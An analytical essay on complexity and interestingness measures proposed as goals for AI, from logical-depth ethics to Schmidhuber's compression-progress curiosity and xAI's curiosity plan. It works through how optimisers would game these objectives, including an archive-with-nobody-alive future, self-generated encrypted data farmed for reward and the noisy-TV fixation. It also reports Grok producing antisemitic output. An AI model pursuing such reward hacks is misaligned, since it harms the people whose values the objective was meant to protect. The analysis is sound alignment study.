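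For random strings, the theorem shows that a constraint meeting some technical conditions can raise effective complexity by at most about the length of the constraint's description. Suppose an observer looks at a wall of random black and white dots and requires every theory to reproduce the first 50 exactly. The wall's effective complexity rises by about 50 bits, all of which come from the observer's requirement. The theorem doesn't cover structured objects, for which a short constraint might raise effective complexity by more than the length of its description.

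Effective complexity therefore isn't determined by the object alone. Even for a string with no physical meaning, like the record of coin tosses, choosing the smallest K(E) is a convention. The other acceptable theories in the table would give 234,600 or 469,000 bits. One reply is that fixing the context makes the value unique, and that the value then also carries information about the context. Gell-Mann would probably have agreed, since he says in Edge's *PLECTICS* that a thing's complexity depends on "who or what is doing the describing".

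This is a reasonable answer for a scientist choosing between theories, but it is less helpful to someone who wants a stand-in for value, because the context then has to include what people care about. A robot tasked with keeping a necktie's effective complexity from falling may wash out a wine stain under the wearer's constraints, but has to preserve it under the dry cleaner's. The formula doesn't determine which constraints are right, so using it this way presupposes a judgement of value.

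Okamoto (2019), in *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory*, tries to avoid some of these difficulties by measuring the complexity of an object's source. He compares a thousand characters typed by a chimpanzee with a thousand from a Shakespeare play. The chimpanzee's source is simple because every string is equally likely, whereas Shakespeare chose among expressions related in complicated ways through the meanings of English words. Okamoto's measure is the size of the smallest circuit that simulates the source. Unlike K(x), this measure is computable.

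But he assumes that somebody already knows the source. A machine that finds a page on the floor lacks that information and may treat the page as fixed. Okamoto's definition allows this, because a source can produce one string with certainty. The chimpanzee's page would then also need a large circuit, perhaps larger than Shakespeare's, because gibberish has no patterns that would allow a smaller one.

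### Coffee and cream

Aaronson and colleagues wanted a measure they could compute for a physical system. A cup of coffee with cream is easy to describe at the start, when the cream sits on top of the coffee, and at the end, when the mixture is uniform. In between, tendrils of cream make it harder to describe. Entropy rises throughout, but complexity in the everyday sense seems to rise and then fall.

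"Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems: The Coffee Automaton" rejects logical depth, partly because no efficient way to estimate it was known and partly because a short, fast program can produce an intricate pattern, which then has low logical depth. The paper instead uses apparent complexity, the information left in an image after smoothing has removed the fine detail. The smoothing has the same role as the constraints in effective complexity. The paper concedes that the smoothing could reflect quirks of human eyesight, but defends averaging over neighbouring cells as a natural choice because physical interactions are local and large features are easier to observe than small ones.

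Their simulated cup is a square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swaps two adjacent cells with different contents. They estimate entropy by compressing the whole grid with gzip and measuring the file size. To estimate apparent complexity, they replace each cell with the average of the square around it, sort the averages into three bins (mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed), and compress the result.

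Estimated entropy rose during the simulation, while estimated complexity rose to a peak and then fell. The peak was proportional to the width of the cup, and the time to reach it was proportional to the number of particles.

A second version of the cup let any number of cream particles share a cell, so each particle moved independently. Its complexity also seemed to rise and fall. This was suspicious because a short calculation gives the average amount of cream in each row of such a cup. When a cell's average lay close to the boundary between two bins, tiny fluctuations moved the cell back and forth between them and created a false pattern. The researchers switched to seven bins and moved a cell to its row's majority value if it was only one bin away. The rise and fall then largely disappeared for the independent particles but remained for the swapping ones.

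The paper proves that apparent complexity stays low for the independent particles, but it has only simulation results for the swapping particles. Gzip gives only an upper bound on description length, so it cannot show that the half-mixed cup has no short description. The paper leaves that proof as an open problem.

Apparent complexity works better than K(x) for the burning library from the first section, because the score falls when the books turn to smoke, provided the smoothing is fine enough to preserve the print. But the peak in the coffee cup doesn't depend on what anyone wants from coffee. A machine told to maximise apparent complexity, or only forbidden to let it fall, would stop stirring halfway even if the person wanted a uniform drink.

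### History, energy and integration

Thermodynamic depth, which Lloyd proposed with Heinz Pagels, is the measure that overrates Bennett's old rock. The notebook page *Complexity Measures* defines it as the entropy of the possible trajectories that lead to an object's present state, and notes that calculating it would mean going back to the beginning of time. Cosma Shalizi, who wrote the page, showed with James Crutchfield that the measure does not work as claimed unless one adds causal states, which group together all the pasts that lead to the same predictions.

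Light-cone complexity is the mutual information between everything that could have affected a point in the past and everything the point could affect in the future. Aaronson and colleagues found that this measure can wrongly give a high score to a fully mixed cup of coffee and cream. If only one randomly chosen particle of cream moves at each step, the random arrangement hardly changes from one moment to the next, so the past predicts the future very well.

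The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson prefers to measure complexity by energy rate density, the energy that flows through an object per second per unit of mass. The Sun produces about 0.0002 watts per kilogram and a resting human body a little over one, so living things score well above stars. A painting scores zero because it needs no flow of energy to persist. A one-kilogram kettle drawing three kilowatts scores about two thousand times as high as a resting person.

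The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information, written Φ, as a measure of consciousness, so it may come closer to something people value for its own sake. Roughly, Φ measures how much the state of a whole system constrains its past and future beyond what its parts do separately. In a 2014 blog post, Scott Aaronson objected that very simple networks of logic gates can have an arbitrarily large Φ if they have enough gates. The theory would then count such a network as more conscious than a human brain, even if it did nothing that looked intelligent. He thought a theory of consciousness had to get the clearest cases right before anyone relied on it for the difficult ones.

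Tononi accepted the consequence, replying that even a plain two-dimensional grid of gates would be conscious if it were large enough, and that intuition is a poor guide to such cases. He asked Aaronson to consider looking at a blank wall, which is an experience of extended space, and argued that grid-like areas of the cortex support it. The disagreement matters a great deal if Φ is used as a goal, because a machine that maximised Φ would have a reason to replace brains with very large grids.

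## Logical depth as an ethical principle and as a machine's goal

The computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye and the philosopher Clément Vidal have built an ethics on logical depth. In *Universal Ethics* they look for a standard of value that any agent, whether a person, a company, a robot or an extraterrestrial, could apply to any object in the universe. They think an ethics centred on human beings cannot provide one. It has trouble explaining why a symphony has value in itself, or saying whether it would be wrong to destroy a newly found planet full of life.

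They prefer to measure complexity by computation and reject measures based on energy. An aluminium ingot, for example, takes a great deal of energy to make but is not complex, so it would rate too highly on emergy, a measure from systems ecology that values a thing by the solar energy that went into making it. They use the running time of an object's shortest program, a simple version of depth that Bennett considered and gave up, and call it suitable as a first approximation.

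Delahaye and Vidal's ethics has three imperatives: preserve organised complexity, augment it, and recursively promote whatever preserves and augments it. They illustrate the recursion with a mathematician who proves a new theorem. Writing a book about the theorem makes it less likely to disappear, founding a library protects the book, and supporting a government that taxes people to build libraries protects the library. The recursion gives value to things with little logical depth of their own, such as a library's burglar alarm or the Earth's climate.

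Function can be preserved as well as structure. They write that nobody misses vacuum-tube computers, because later machines can do everything the old ones did. That is sensible, but logical depth doesn't explain it, since a design doesn't become any shallower when it goes out of use.

### Five ways of adding up depth

The instruction to augment complexity leaves open whose complexity to augment. Delahaye and Vidal imagine dividing the universe into components C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ, which could be people, countries or galaxies, and list five possible goals:

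- Global: maximise D(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ), the depth of everything taken together.
- Additive: maximise D(C₁) + D(C₂) + … + D(Cₙ).
- Egalitarian: maximise the depth of the shallowest component.
- Elitist: maximise the depth of the deepest component.
- Nashian: maximise the product D(C₁) × D(C₂) × … × D(Cₙ), which they present as a compromise between the egalitarian and elitist goals.

Suppose one town, North, has a library of depth 6, and another, South, has a different library of depth 2. A donor can pay either for copies of all North's books for South or for a new work of depth 5 for North. Assume for simplicity that the depths of different works add up, as they roughly would on a serial machine, and that copies add nothing to a collection that already has the original.

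| Plan | North | South | Global | Additive | Egalitarian | Elitist | Nashian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Copy North's books for South | 6 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| New work for North | 11 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 11 | 22 |

The global and elitist goals favour the new work, and the other three favour the copies. On a parallel machine, a collection is only as deep as its deepest work, so the new work would add nothing to any of the scores.

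Delahaye and Vidal don't choose among the five. They argue that any ethics has to settle how to distribute what it values, including one that aims to maximise happiness. The comparison with happiness only partly holds, because two equally happy people have twice the happiness of one, while two identical books together have about the depth of one. Anyone who wants to count both books has to put them in separate components. A thousand copies of a novel would then count once if they were all in one warehouse, but a thousand times if each were in a different village.

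The additive goal also rewards copying, which the slow growth law does not prevent. A machine that maximised the sum would find the deepest object available and put a copy in every component. If the components are people, the additive goal handles murder correctly, because each victim counts in full. But someone first has to choose people as the components, rather than cells or cities, and that choice already depends on a view about who matters.

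### Copies, destruction, happiness and genius

How bad Delahaye and Vidal consider destruction depends on these choices. Erasing a few redundant copies is hardly bad under the global goal, but an egalitarian would object to destroying a town's only copy of a book even if other towns have it. Copies also let more people build on a work, and under the recursive imperative, this is a reason to keep them. Endangered species get special protection for the same reason as the last copy of a book, and they cite Noah, who saved a breeding pair of each kind.

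They also allow for deletion when data are easy to rebuild. Tables of prime numbers were worth compiling in the nineteenth century, but now mostly waste storage because computers can generate primes quickly. Yet the same paper gives the string of prime numbers as an example of a deep object. Computers made a table of primes easier to recompute without changing its depth, which is a mathematical fact. Their advice to delete therefore seems to depend on how easily data can be recomputed rather than on depth.

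They treat happiness as a means. Pleasure and pain evolved to keep organisms alive, which preserves complexity, and happy people tend to develop their abilities and relationships. On their account, hurting someone is bad because it damages the person's structure or makes them less effective. This covers many cases, but it implies that a pain that does no lasting damage is not bad in itself. If a composer wrote deeper music when miserable, an ethics of depth would give us a reason to keep the composer miserable.

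Delahaye and Vidal concede that their ethics, strictly applied, would seem to make a genius worth more than an average person. They reply that people generally regard all human lives as equal, that denying this would cause serious social and political difficulties, and that equal rights seem best for "global social efficiency". This defends equality by its results, which is the wrong kind of reason for someone who believes that people are equal whatever they produce. They judge dictatorship by its results too. If totalitarian societies proved better at preserving and creating complexity at all levels, people should prefer them, though Delahaye and Vidal think democracies do better.

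The problem of genius may also be smaller than Delahaye and Vidal suppose. By Bennett's reasoning about the beer-can tab and the Alhambra, a genius and anyone else share so much biological and cultural history that their total depths would be close. Delahaye and Vidal acknowledge that the answer depends on whether one starts counting from a person's birth, the parents' birth, the origin of life or the origin of the universe. An early starting point makes people nearly equal in depth to one another but also to much of their litter, while a late one separates people from litter and from one another.

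Asked whether a murderer's biological complexity deserves respect, they answer that one has to weigh it against the damage to victims and society, and that preserving complexity may sometimes matter less than augmenting or promoting it. They don't specify how much weight each of these three imperatives should get. A person can still use the framework to think through a case, but a machine would need further instructions to optimise it.

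### Is the Bitcoin blockchain deep, and is it valuable?

Delahaye and Vidal give one example specific enough to check, the blockchain, which is Bitcoin's public record of payments. They write that its great logical depth makes it nearly impossible to falsify, and they offer it as a concrete link between depth and intrinsic value.

To add a block of payments to the record, computers called miners search for a number that passes a test. They run the number and the block through a hash function, which scrambles its input into a random-looking string, and the result must fall below a set target. The best known method is to try one number after another. Suppose that one number in a trillion passes, which is far easier than the real test. For each block, a program that prints the record can either include the winning number, which takes about 40 extra bits, or search for it again, which takes about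 a trillion tries. Over 900,000 blocks, the quick program that includes the numbers is about 36 million bits longer than necessary. This rules it out at any ordinary significance level, so the record is deep, provided that the hash function has no shortcut.

That holds on a serial machine. A parallel machine with enough processors could try all the numbers for a block at once, and the depth would shrink to little more than the time needed to go through the blocks in order.

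Depth makes Bitcoin's record hard to forge, because anyone who alters an old payment has to repeat the search for that block and for every later one. But nearly all the depth lies in the winning numbers. The payments, which are what users care about, are mostly accidental data that a program can print quickly. A chain of blocks full of gibberish would be just as deep if miners had worked as hard on it. If every user abandoned Bitcoin, the record would lose its purpose but keep its depth, and the imperative to augment complexity would still favour mining more blocks. The example therefore shows that depth can be valuable to people who want forgery to be difficult, but not that depth is valuable in itself.

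### A goal for a supercontroller

In September 2014 a user of LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, proposed using logical depth as the goal of an extremely powerful machine. The user, who posted as sbenthall, had just heard the philosopher Nick Bostrom speak in Berkeley. *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* (2014) asks what one should tell a "supercontroller" to optimise, meaning a machine that is perfectly effective at optimising whatever function it receives. The aim was to preserve human history and let it continue, without a description of human values. sbenthall proposed that the machine maximise

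f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u),

where u is a description of the universe at some future time and h is a description of human society when the goal is set. D(u) is the depth of that future, and D(u/h) is the depth that remains for a program that already has the human record. sbenthall wanted a future that was interesting but still ours. The hope was that f would favour worlds that took human history as their input and built on it.

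A commenter named Manfred asked why such a future should contain living people. The machine might overwrite a brain with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Or it might keep something shaped like a brain but make its neurons fire in a pattern that encodes the running times of other programs. sbenthall replied that a SAT solver would lower the score by raising D(u), which is in the denominator.

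The reply doesn't account for the numerator, D(u/h). Suppose h has a depth of 100 and depths add up, a simplification sbenthall also made. If humanity continues and adds 50 units, D(u) is 150 and D(u/h) is 50, so f is one third. If machines erase humanity and produce 150 units of depth by solving logic puzzles, the human record doesn't help compute the result, so D(u) and D(u/h) are both 150 and f is 1. The formula scores the future that makes no use of humanity higher, the opposite of what sbenthall wanted.

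Manfred then suggested a dystopia in which people survive as parts of a computer, passing symbols according to rules. sbenthall named it the Universal Chinese Turing Factory, after John Searle's Chinese room, and contrasted it with a Montessori World in which everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition. sbenthall argued that people in the factory are interchangeable cogs running someone else's algorithm, whereas in the Montessori World humanity is the algorithm. Manfred saw no reason why the two worlds should differ predictably in depth if measured at the level of physics.

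While answering, sbenthall began to doubt the mathematics and tried a repair:

(D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u).

In the example, the future in which people carry on now scores (100 + 50)/150 = 1, and the one in which machines replace them scores (100 + 150)/150, or about 1.67. The repair leaves the two futures in the wrong order, and it can never change the order of futures of equal depth, because it adds the same amount to each score.

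### The one-time pad

Manfred's next objection used a one-time pad, the same XOR method that hid a deep string behind coin tosses. In his example, Alice and her allies have a long string of nearly random digits that Bob lacks. Using the digits as the pad, Alice can send a message that is deep to anyone who has them but looks shallow to Bob. Similarly, if h serves as the pad, a machine could fill the universe with patterns that look like noise, so that D(u) is small but D(u/h) is large. The ratio f would then be enormous, even if nothing in that universe were good for anyone.

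sbenthall answered that random digits shouldn't affect depth, since a program for a deep string runs no faster when someone appends noise to it. The human record was deep, sbenthall added, and so unlike Alice's digits. The first point is true of appended noise, but Alice does more than append. Without the digits, the quickest near-shortest program for her coded message simply prints it. Someone who has the digits also has a much shorter program, which computes the original message and then encodes it, so the print program no longer qualifies and the coded message counts as deep. Nor does it help that h is deep overall. Any full record of humanity contains a vast number of accidents, such as people's names and the dates of their deaths, and a machine could use these as its random digits.

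The exchange led sbenthall to drop the ratio and ask about D(u) − D(u/h), describing it as "like the opposite of what I originally proposed". This difference closes the one-time-pad loophole, because a universe with small D(u) and large D(u/h) scores below zero.

Another commenter in the thread complained that the original formula didn't even settle whether it was better to stub one's toe or not. If it couldn't rank two such similar outcomes, the commenter saw little reason to trust it with every outcome a powerful machine might devise. The commenter added that people might produce the most depth when in pain, in which case the machine would torture them. sbenthall replied that the goal was only to keep humanity in existence, and that humanity exists even though people stub their toes all the time.

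### A difference instead of a ratio

Ten days after the first post, sbenthall published *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* (2014), which makes the difference the goal:

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h).

The score g is the amount of computing that the human record saves in producing the future u. sbenthall compared two futures of equal depth. In one, the processes that make up human life run for another couple of thousand years. In the other, crystals cover the Earth and produce self-replicating grey goo, and every trace of human culture and DNA is gone. g is higher for the first future because the human record saves a lot of the computing needed to produce it, but none of the computing needed for the second. sbenthall claimed only that maximising g would keep humanity in existence, and hoped that the result would also be tolerable to live in.

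One commenter doubted even that, because human brains are inefficient computers and the shortest computation would probably bypass them. sbenthall answered that the processes need not run on brains, and that people could move to more efficient hardware. That would already allow the machine to replace bodies with anything that carries out the same computation.

Another commenter said that a machine maximising g would take h, hash it repeatedly, and tile the universe with the result. Password software uses repeated hashing, called key stretching, to make each guess take more computation. sbenthall objected that hashing once and tiling would limit the universe's depth, and that much depended on whether the hashed value was random. The commenter replied that the tiling wasn't meant literally and that the machine would just keep hashing.

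sbenthall was right to ask about randomness. An ordinary hash function produces a short string, typically 256 bits. For someone without h, probably no program for those bits is much shorter than one that prints them, so the string is shallow. Someone who has h also has a short program that repeats the hashing, and that program is slow. D(u) is then small, D(u/h) is large, and g is negative. A reversible scramble that keeps all the information in h would do better. If it has no shortcut, a million rounds add about a million rounds' work to D(u), but they add the same amount to D(u/h), so g stays near D(h) however long the scrambling goes on.

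Another commenter proposed putting people in stasis pods and superheating the moon. sbenthall replied that heat adds entropy, not depth, and offered a better version of the objection, "freeze humanity and then create fractal grey goo". D(u) would then be very high, and sbenthall estimated D(u/h) at roughly D(u) − D(h). Subtracting this from D(u) gives a score of roughly D(h), the same as for the scrambled record. sbenthall thought the mathematics might need a more thorough look.

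### An archive with nobody alive

The value D(h) keeps turning up because it is roughly the highest score that any future can have. Take a near-shortest program that computes h, and another that computes u from h. Running one after the other produces u, and the combined program can be compressed by little more than the two could separately. It follows that

D(u) ≤ D(h) + D(u/h), and so g(u) ≤ D(h),

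apart from small terms and a small change in the significance level. sbenthall had stated nearly the same inequality in the first thread, as a rough rule, but didn't use it to find the maximum of g.

Suppose the machine stores h in a sealed vault, kills everyone and fills the rest of the universe with something shallow, such as cold gas. The vault makes D(u) about equal to D(h). A program given h can quickly produce this universe by copying h and describing the gas, so D(u/h) is close to zero. The score is therefore close to its maximum, D(h). The table again gives h a depth of 100.

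| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | g(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People carry on and add 50 units of art and science | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| People add 50 units as parts of a computer | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| People lie frozen beside a fractal of depth 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A vault holds h and nobody is alive | 100 | about 0 | about 100 |
| Machines erase people and records and solve puzzles | 150 | 150 | 0 |

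The argument needs several assumptions. The record must be deep, since otherwise every future scores near zero or below. The vault must hold the record in full, because a copy compressed to its shortest program would be shallow. Reading the vault must take far less time than computing h from scratch. The formula must also apply to a snapshot of the universe, as g does, without adding to the score for what is happening in it.

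Unrelated depth elsewhere makes no difference on a serial machine, since it adds equally to both terms. On a parallel machine it can lower the score, because a deeper object elsewhere hides the contribution of h. A maximiser would then have a reason to destroy an older and more eventful alien civilisation. (sbenthall had noticed that f might lead to "unnecessary militancy against extra-terrestrial life".)

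The machine may not even need to build a vault. VAuroch, a commenter on the second post, pointed out that the programmers would have to supply h before the machine could act. If the machine keeps its own copy unpacked in memory, and u describes the whole universe including the machine, that copy is enough. The machine can then turn the Earth into puzzle solvers and still score about 100. In the comparison with the crystals and grey goo, sbenthall assumed that every trace of humanity was gone, but a machine maximising g would deliberately leave one.

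The formula gives a future with living people and a future with an archive the same score, so it does not ensure that humanity is preserved, as sbenthall had claimed it would. Small differences would then decide which future the machine chose. People lose documents, demolish buildings and change their languages, so a living society may gradually lose some of the depth in h, whereas a sealed vault keeps it. A machine that was unsure what people would do might well choose the vault as the safer option.

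*From Algorithmic Information Theory* (2012) calls depth the "computational replacement cost of an object" and gives the example of a mass extinction that destroys the genetic code for vertebrate eyes. Evolving them again would take a vast number of animal lifetimes. But if the code survived in a freezer, the replacement cost would stay low even if no animal were left that could see.

Someone in the first thread came close to the archive objection by asking why robots shouldn't scan every brain onto a hard drive, lock it away and kill everyone. sbenthall replied that starting again without the computing humanity had already done would be inefficient. But storing people through dangerous times seemed to sbenthall roughly like freezing the sick until a cure exists, and so still a way of maintaining human existence. However, people freeze the sick to revive them later, and g doesn't reward revival,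 because whatever revived people created would add as much to D(u/h) as to D(u).

Continually updating h, as sbenthall had suggested for the first formula, might fix this. The maximum score would then rise as the human record grew deeper, so a machine whose goal included later scores would have a reason to keep people adding to the record. But it would also have a reason to add material itself. If a deep fractal counted as part of the human record, the machine could raise the maximum without anyone's help. Somebody would have to define which additions were human, and most of the difficulty would then lie in defining h rather than in measuring depth.

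A commenter on the second post had already argued that h "is doing almost all of the work", since anyone who had specified everything that might matter about humanity could simply tell the machine not to let it cease to exist. The commenter granted that g avoids the need to define "cease to exist", but thought this a small gain compared with the difficulty of specifying h, and warned that the machine might concentrate on inessential parts of h. VAuroch agreed that the specification was the hard part. sbenthall replied that nobody would have to work out the essence of humanity, because h could include anything that might be relevant, from DNA and neural architecture to all of recorded history, and would therefore contain human values somewhere.

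Including the values is easier than finding them, and g doesn't help with finding them. It measures only how much computing each part of h saves. Most of that computing probably went into biological evolution, which left evidence in every genome. Much of what distinguishes one person's diary from another's is accidental and adds almost no depth. If the vault were too small for the whole record, a machine maximising g would keep the genomes rather than the diaries.

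## Curiosity, compression progress and interestingness as goals

Since 1990, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on measures that depend on an observer who is still learning from what it observes. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he proposed rewarding an agent whenever it finds a shorter description of what it has already observed. A human record sealed in a vault would soon score nothing under such a measure, because no one would be learning from it, but it could keep its full score under a formula that rates a snapshot of the universe.

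The agent stores everything it sees and does. A compressor keeps looking for shorter ways to encode that history, while a controller chooses the agent's actions and learns which ones bring reward. When the compressor improves from p_old to p_new, the agent receives

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h),

where h is the history so far and C(p, h) is the number of bits that compressor p needs to encode it. Both compressors work on the same history, so r counts only the bits that learning has saved.

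Suppose a robot watches a lamp for 1,000 seconds and records each second whether it is on or off. At first it finds no pattern and stores all 1,000 bits. Then it finds that the lamp repeats a 20-second sequence. The sequence takes 20 bits and the instruction to repeat it takes, say, 80 more, so the robot gets a reward of 900 for the 900 bits it saves. It gets no further reward for watching the same lamp for longer.

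| What the robot watches | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room it already knows | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| The lamp, before it finds the pattern | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| The lamp again, for another 1,000 seconds | 101 | 101 | 0 |
| Television static | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for the static, but the robot gets no more reward from static than from the dark. The reward also depends on the observer, since a second robot that already knew the lamp's pattern would get none from watching it.

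### Beauty, science and art

Schmidhuber uses the same quantities to explain what people find beautiful and interesting. He holds that, among comparable things, the most beautiful to an observer is the one that observer can encode in the fewest bits. Someone who has seen many faces can store a typical face and record each new one as deviations from it, so a face with small deviations takes few bits to encode and looks beautiful. He defines interestingness as the rate at which beauty increases as the observer learns. A beautiful thing therefore becomes boring once the observer has learned whatever makes it simple.

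Science fits this account. Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that replaces many separate records of falling apples and moving planets, and Einstein's theory saved further bits by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber thinks artists do something similar when they connect things nobody had connected before, although the viewer may feel the progress without being able to say what became simpler. A listener should avoid both a song they have just heard ten times and one in a wholly unfamiliar style, because neither offers a pattern they can quickly learn. Schmidhuber also applies the theory to jokes and to the grin he saw in the mirror while learning to juggle.

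These examples make a decent case that people enjoy learning, but he acknowledges that they are mostly anecdotes. He proposes experiments to test whether people feel the most reward when their predictions are improving fastest. He also leaves out much of what people call beautiful, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that recalls a first kiss, because those pleasures come from other rewards.

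In the formal framework, the agent's total reward is the sum of a curiosity reward and an external reward, which might penalise bumping into walls. Schmidhuber sets aside the possibility that curiosity may be harmful and "kill the cat". According to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he has gone further elsewhere, arguing that a superintelligence's only goal should be to find simple explanations for what it observes. Such a machine would supposedly see humans as natural allies because they produce science and art.

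### Encrypting data and revealing the key

Schmidhuber presented this idea at the Singularity Summit in 2009, and Yudkowsky objected in the question session. Yudkowsky retold the exchange in a 2016 talk at Stanford, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *AI Alignment*. He said that science does help a machine compress its observations, but that the machine would get the maximum score from a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then "reveals the cryptographic key to you".

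Adding up the rewards over the machine's whole life shows why this works. If it starts with an empty history, then

total reward = (bits that new data take up on arrival) − (bits that the whole history takes up at the end).

In the lamp example, this is 1,000 − 100 = 900. Receiving data that look random does not reduce the machine's reward. The reward is highest when the data look as random as possible on arrival and later turn out to be almost completely regular.

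Suppose a device encrypts a million ones with a random 256-bit key. The machine can't distinguish the result from noise, so it stores a million bits. Then the device reveals the key. If the machine already has a decryption program, it can now replace the million bits with the key and a short note of how many ones to encrypt, perhaps 300 bits in total. It earns 999,700 for the bits saved, over a thousand times what it earned from the lamp. The next device uses a new key, so the machine can earn the same amount again. Each device has to choose its key at random and hide it from the machine until the end, because data the machine could already predict would take few bits to store in the first place.

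This process doesn't involve people or any discovery about the world. *Taking the AI's Perspective* estimates that a machine could find simple explanations thousands or millions of times faster this way than by talking with living humans.

To stop the machine from tricking itself, the formula could ignore data that the machine has arranged to receive, but this rule would also exclude scientists' experiments and artists' work on their own drawings. Schmidhuber counts the artists' work as a central case of compression progress. Subtracting the bits that new data take up on arrival from the machine's reward would remove the gain from the devices, but it would also cancel the first term of the sum. The machine would then just minimise the length of its history, which it could do by sitting in a dark room.

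Adding an external reward doesn't help much if the curiosity reward can grow without limit. A reward of 10 for delivering a parcel counts for little beside a curiosity reward of 999,700 for a revealed key. A sensible engineer would probably cap the curiosity reward, but then the external reward has to represent nearly everything that people care about.

Schmidhuber does not appear to have answered the example in print. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview posted online, he wrote more broadly that all attempts to make AI provably friendly to human values "seem doomed". He argued that once somebody publishes a practical recipe for self-improving AI, users will give it many different goals, competition for resources will decide which goals spread, and the survivors will define what is good. If he is right about the competition, even a well-chosen goal may not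 last, but that does not show that compression progress is a good goal to choose.

### The noisy television

In 1990, Schmidhuber designed curious systems that earned reward for wrong predictions, on the assumption that a predictor with large errors would improve. The following year he pointed out that such a system would fixate on noise, because its errors there never shrink, and he switched to rewarding improvement in its predictions. Researchers call this fixation the noisy TV problem, after the example of an agent that never stops watching a screen of static.

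Many later systems still used prediction error, which is much easier to calculate. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. The agents often scored well anyway, because dying usually returns the player to a familiar opening screen, which is easy to predict and so earns little reward. When two curious agents played each other at Pong, however, they learned to prolong the rallies instead of trying to win.

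To test the effect of noise, the researchers put a television in a three-dimensional maze with a reward at the end. The agent could change the channel, which brought up a random image, so it could produce a surprise at any time. It learned to reach the end of the maze far more slowly than without the television, though some agents reached it reliably after longer training.

Later the same year, Burda, Edwards and two other researchers published random network distillation. In this method, the agent predicts the output of a fixed, randomly chosen neural network that looks at the current image, rather than predicting what will happen next. It can therefore eventually learn the right answer for any image that keeps coming back. The method beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. The agent eventually stops watching a television with a limited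 number of channels, but one that never repeats an image can still keep it watching.

Other methods come closer to separating noise from things the agent has yet to learn. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) reviews several of them. An agent can train a group of models and explore where their predictions disagree. On static, the models should all learn to predict the same average grey, so the disagreement disappears. An agent can also measure how much an observation changes its beliefs, or how much its performance improves.

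According to Herrmann and Schmidhuber, measures of progress tell an agent how much it can learn from an object only after it has studied that object. A system that generates its own training data needs to know this beforehand. It could train a second model to predict its progress, but what counts as interesting changes as the system learns, each example for the second model may require a full training run, and it is hard to tell which item in a large batch caused an improvement.

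They therefore ask whether past progress can predict future progress. The shortest program that prints both the agent's compressed history and a new object within r steps gets shorter in sudden drops as r increases, and each drop is a discovery. If the object is noise, it produces no drop. If it has a pattern of its own, there is a drop, but only the object's own description gets shorter. In the most interesting case, the object also shortens the description of things the agent saw long ago.

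Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the chance of another drop shrinks exponentially with the time since the last one, and experiments with three simple kinds of computer program agree. This gives an agent a principled reason to stop watching the television after a long stretch without progress. The agent would also give up on logically deep objects, however valuable, because their shortest programs take so long to run. Yudkowsky's devices could reveal a key every second, so an agent that judged them by their record would always have seen recent progress and have reason to keep watching.

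### Asking a language model what is interesting

OMNI, a method that Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2023, is meant for agents that face a huge number of possible tasks. Measuring learning progress helps such an agent avoid tasks that are too easy or too hard, but it can still waste time on trivial variations. After learning to collect two pieces of wood, it may go on to three, then four, making measurable progress each time. OMNI uses a large language model to identify which of the remaining tasks would be interestingly new, given what the agent can already do. In simulated worlds, agents trained this way learned more of the worthwhile tasks than agents guided by learning progress alone.

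OMNI-EPIC, a successor from 2024, uses a language model to invent new tasks instead of relying on a fixed list. The model also writes the code that simulates the world and checks whether the agent has succeeded. To avoid repetition, a language model rejects tasks that are too similar to earlier ones.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt how far it will generalise. It effectively selects what a human would want to learn next, and an AI system that learns differently from humans may make progress on other things. They add that language models have no special access to what they could still learn to compress. In areas where humans haven't yet developed intuitions, a model may be unable to tell a promising direction from an unproductive one.

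Closeness to human judgement is an advantage in a stand-in for human values. A language model would probably rate the ten-thousandth encrypted stream of ones as dull. But OMNI lacks the appeal of a formula, since its judgements come from a model trained on a vast amount of human writing and are only as dependable as that model. People are also interested in many things they don't want to happen. Historians find wars fascinating, for example, and a machine that accurately imitated human interest might favour another war.

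### Musk's curious AI

In July 2023, Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a way to make a superintelligence safe, during an online discussion of plans for his new AI company, xAI. Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes the argument. Musk said an AI that was trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", much as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality explicitly, which requires deciding whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI that knows what is good could easily flip to the opposite.

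By 2025 Musk was putting more weight on truth. In an interview with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath late that year, he named truth, beauty and curiosity as the most important things for an AI. The plan had already started badly with xAI's chatbot, Grok. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another page from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recounts that xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that it was too eager to please, and planned to train new versions on cleaned-up data. The incident is evidence that xAI could not reliably give its model the attitude it wanted, but it is little evidence of what a truly curious machine would do.

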